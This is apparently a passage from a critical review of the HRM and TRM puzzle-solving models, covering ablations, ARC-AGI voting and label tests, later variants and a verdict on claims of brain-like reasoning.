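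| Version of TRM | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.4% |
| Two separate networks for the two jobs | 82.4% |
| Seven states | 77.6% |
| One state | 71.9% |
| Four layers and fewer steps | 79.5% |
| No averaging of parameters over training | 79.9% |
| Attention between cells | 74.7% |
| Fewer steps per pass, as in HRM | 73.7% |
| HRM's learning rule | 56.5% |
| *HRM, for comparison* | *55.0%* |

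Splitting the work between two networks is the most visible part of HRM's design, but it made TRM worse by five points, even though it doubled the number of parameters. This is probably because the larger model overfits when trained on only 1,000 puzzles. With more data, two networks might do as well as one or better.

Bringing back HRM's learning rule did the most damage, lowering the score by 31 points. This rule is the part of HRM that Wang and colleagues supported with a specific argument from neuroscience, as well as one from mathematics. The mathematical argument requires the model's state to have settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau points out that HRM assumes this after only four steps, and that the state has not settled even in the HRM paper's own example, which runs for many more steps. The rule does save memory, since TRM ran out of memory at some higher step counts that HRM could handle.

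One result favours HRM's design. TRM does much better with two states than with one, and it updates the state that holds its working six times as often as the state that holds its answer, so it has kept a fast state and a slow state. Jolicoeur-Martineau explains that a solver needs to store both its current answer and how it got there. This explanation doesn't rely on a comparison with the brain, and it predicts the result as well as one that does. It also fits the swapped-state experiments on Sudoku, though not those on mazes.

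Having two states matters less in HRM itself, since the single-state versions built by Ge and colleagues and by Rodrigues and Kang did about as well as the original. Perhaps a model benefits from separate states only when training backpropagates the error through the steps that update them. Nobody has tested this explanation on HRM.

These ablations are a better guide to Sudoku than to puzzles in general. Removing attention raised TRM's Sudoku score by almost 13 points, but the version without attention solved none of the mazes and only 29.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The table also has no repeated training runs. With 423,000 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles hardly affects the scores, but random initialization could account for part of a five-point gap, though not plausibly for a gap of 31 points.

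### What one trained TRM does on ARC-AGI

TRM inherited HRM's labels, altered copies and voting. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these contribute in a TRM that ARC Prize trained and published. It scores the model's single best answer to each of the 400 public tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Vote over 1,000 altered copies | 40.00% |
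| One attempt at the original task | 29.25% |
| Vote, with the same blank label for every task | 0.00% |
| Vote, with wrong labels chosen at random | 0.00% |

Voting accounts for more than a quarter of the score. A person doesn't solve 1,000 rotated and recoloured versions of a puzzle and then pick the most common answer, so 29.25% is the fairer figure to compare with a person's first attempt.

TRM's zero scores with a blank label are partly good news, because they show that it depends on what it learned from the demonstrations. The label is its only link to the demonstrations, so blanking it amounts to withholding them.

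Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the label works like a key that retrieves a stored program for each task, which a shared network then carries out. This fits ARC Prize's finding that HRM learns mostly from each task's own demonstrations, but they did not examine the network's internals to confirm their suggestion. They also write that the evaluation tasks' labels do not occur in training. That conflicts with ARC Prize's account of how HRM uses labels, and a label that training had never adjusted seems unlikely to select the right rule.

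The researchers then checked TRM's answers after each step of its loop. It had solved 38.25% of the tasks after the first step, 40.38% after the second and 40.50% after the fourth. Running two more steps than were used in training changed nothing. On these tasks, TRM's later steps make only small corrections to its first answer.

However, they measured this with the vote in place. Voting over a thousand attempts can correct many of the errors that later steps would otherwise have fixed, so the loop might matter more to a single attempt. The study also covers only one trained model, which used four steps rather than the six in the original TRM paper. But ARC Prize reached much the same conclusion through different experiments on HRM, which makes the finding more credible.

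### Replies and later variants

HRM's makers did not change their public account after these tests. In November 2025, three months after ARC Prize's analysis, *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted Sapient co-founder William Chen crediting the results to "just" a change in the architecture. "It's not guessing," Chen said of HRM. "It's thinking." He also argued that conventional models run into the limits of probability, however many layers they have. These remarks do not address the finding that an ordinary transformer does nearly as well in the same loop.

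The company's later work is a better reply, because HRM-Text, which uses the two-level design, beat the ordinary transformer trained alongside it. But HRM-Text is a much larger model trained on text, so its result cannot show that the hierarchy explains HRM's puzzle scores, though the hierarchy may still be useful elsewhere.

#### More attempts for HRM

Ren and Liu kept HRM's architecture and combined three changes to raise its Sudoku score from 55.0% to 96.9%. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data raised the score to 59.9% by itself, and taking a vote among ten checkpoints from the same training run raised it to 64.2% by itself. The most effective single change was to rename the digits of each puzzle in nine different ways, let HRM solve every version and take a vote, which raised the score to 73.2%.

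Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku doesn't change its logic, so a person who could solve one version could solve the other. But voting across renamed versions improves HRM's score, which could not happen if HRM always solved every version or none. It must often solve one version of a puzzle and fail on another, even though its training data included puzzles with renamed digits.

Ren and Liu take the success of extra attempts as further evidence that HRM guesses, arguing that careful reasoning should depend less on the number of tries. This is only partly convincing, because people who reason carefully also catch mistakes by starting again. HRM's sensitivity to names is harder to reconcile with careful reasoning.

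#### More attempts for TRM

Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, found that TRM also gets stuck near wrong answers. To fix this, they add random noise to its state at every pass, run many attempts in parallel and choose among them using the output originally used to decide when to stop. This output predicts surprisingly well whether an answer is right. On one puzzle that TRM had failed, 8 of 100 noisy attempts found the solution and the rest stayed stuck.

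With this method and no new training, TRM's score on the hard Sudokus rose from 87.28% to 98.75%. On a set of five types of pencil puzzle, it rose from 62.6% to 91.2%. The best single language model scored 34.7% when it answered directly, and seven models together solved 55.1%, counting a puzzle as solved if any one of them got it right.

This is an impressive result for a network with 7 million parameters, but it again compares a specialist with generalists, since TRM had trained on these five types of puzzle. The language models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

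#### Other parts in the same loop

If the loop is what matters, it should also work with a different network inside. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (Wang and Reid, 2026) replaced most of TRM's attention with Mamba-2, a component that reads its input in sequence and keeps a running summary. The new model had almost the same number of parameters and scored 45.88% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 43.88% for the original.

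The result shows that the loop still works after a substantial change to the network inside it. It is not evidence that Mamba-2 is better, because a two-point difference on 400 tasks could be chance. The maze results add no useful evidence because accuracy swung between 6% and 85% from one checkpoint to another.

Other researchers adopted the refinement loop far more than the brain-inspired hierarchy. ARC Prize (2025) named refinement loops the theme of 2025 in its review of that year's contest.

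### The verdict

The reasoning claim holds in a narrow form. HRM learned something about Sudoku and mazes that works on new puzzles of the same type, while a single-pass transformer of the same size learned nothing useful. On ARC-AGI, it learned rules from a handful of demonstrations and applied them to new grids, on both hidden and public tasks. But HRM could fail a Sudoku with one empty cell until Ren and Liu added easier puzzles to its training, relabeling a puzzle's digits can change whether HRM solves it, and it cannot attempt a new ARC-AGI task without first training on it. None of these studies tested whether HRM's rules work on larger grids or longer chains of operations, so the claim of "general-purpose reasoning" remains unsupported.

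There is no good evidence that HRM reasons like a person. Its makers did not compare its errors with people's, or check whether the puzzles that are harder for people are also harder for HRM. Outsiders' findings suggest that it does not reason like a person. A person reads the demonstrations and answers within minutes, while HRM needs hours of training on them. When Ge and colleagues let HRM stop early, it solved some difficult Sudokus in a few passes, which they contrast with the long series of deductions that people make. The likeness to the mouse cortex is only a correlation.

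The component claim needs a separate verdict for each part. The hierarchy, which Wang and colleagues emphasised most, adds at most a few points on ARC-AGI-1 and has no detectable effect on Sudoku. The learning rule saves memory but greatly reduced TRM's performance. Early stopping saves training time but does not improve the answers.

The exception is the refinement loop, with a correction after every pass, which is a major cause of HRM's success. Wang and colleagues justified the loop by citing feedback connections and rhythms in the brain, so they can fairly claim that a biologically motivated part works. But looped transformers existed years earlier, and diffusion models learn in much the same way without any basis in neuroscience, so the loop's success is weak evidence that imitating the brain helped.

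HRM's efficiency held up best. It solved more than half of the extremely hard Sudokus it was tested on after seeing 1,000 original examples, and about a third of ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks, with networks small enough to train in hours on modest hardware. ARC Prize confirmed the ARC-AGI-1 result and called it impressive for the model's size. Others soon improved on HRM using smaller networks and the same amount of original data, and Ren and Liu showed that the original architecture could solve nearly all of those Sudokus. HRM was an advance in getting small networks to solve hard puzzles, but its makers attributed that advance to the wrong part of the system.
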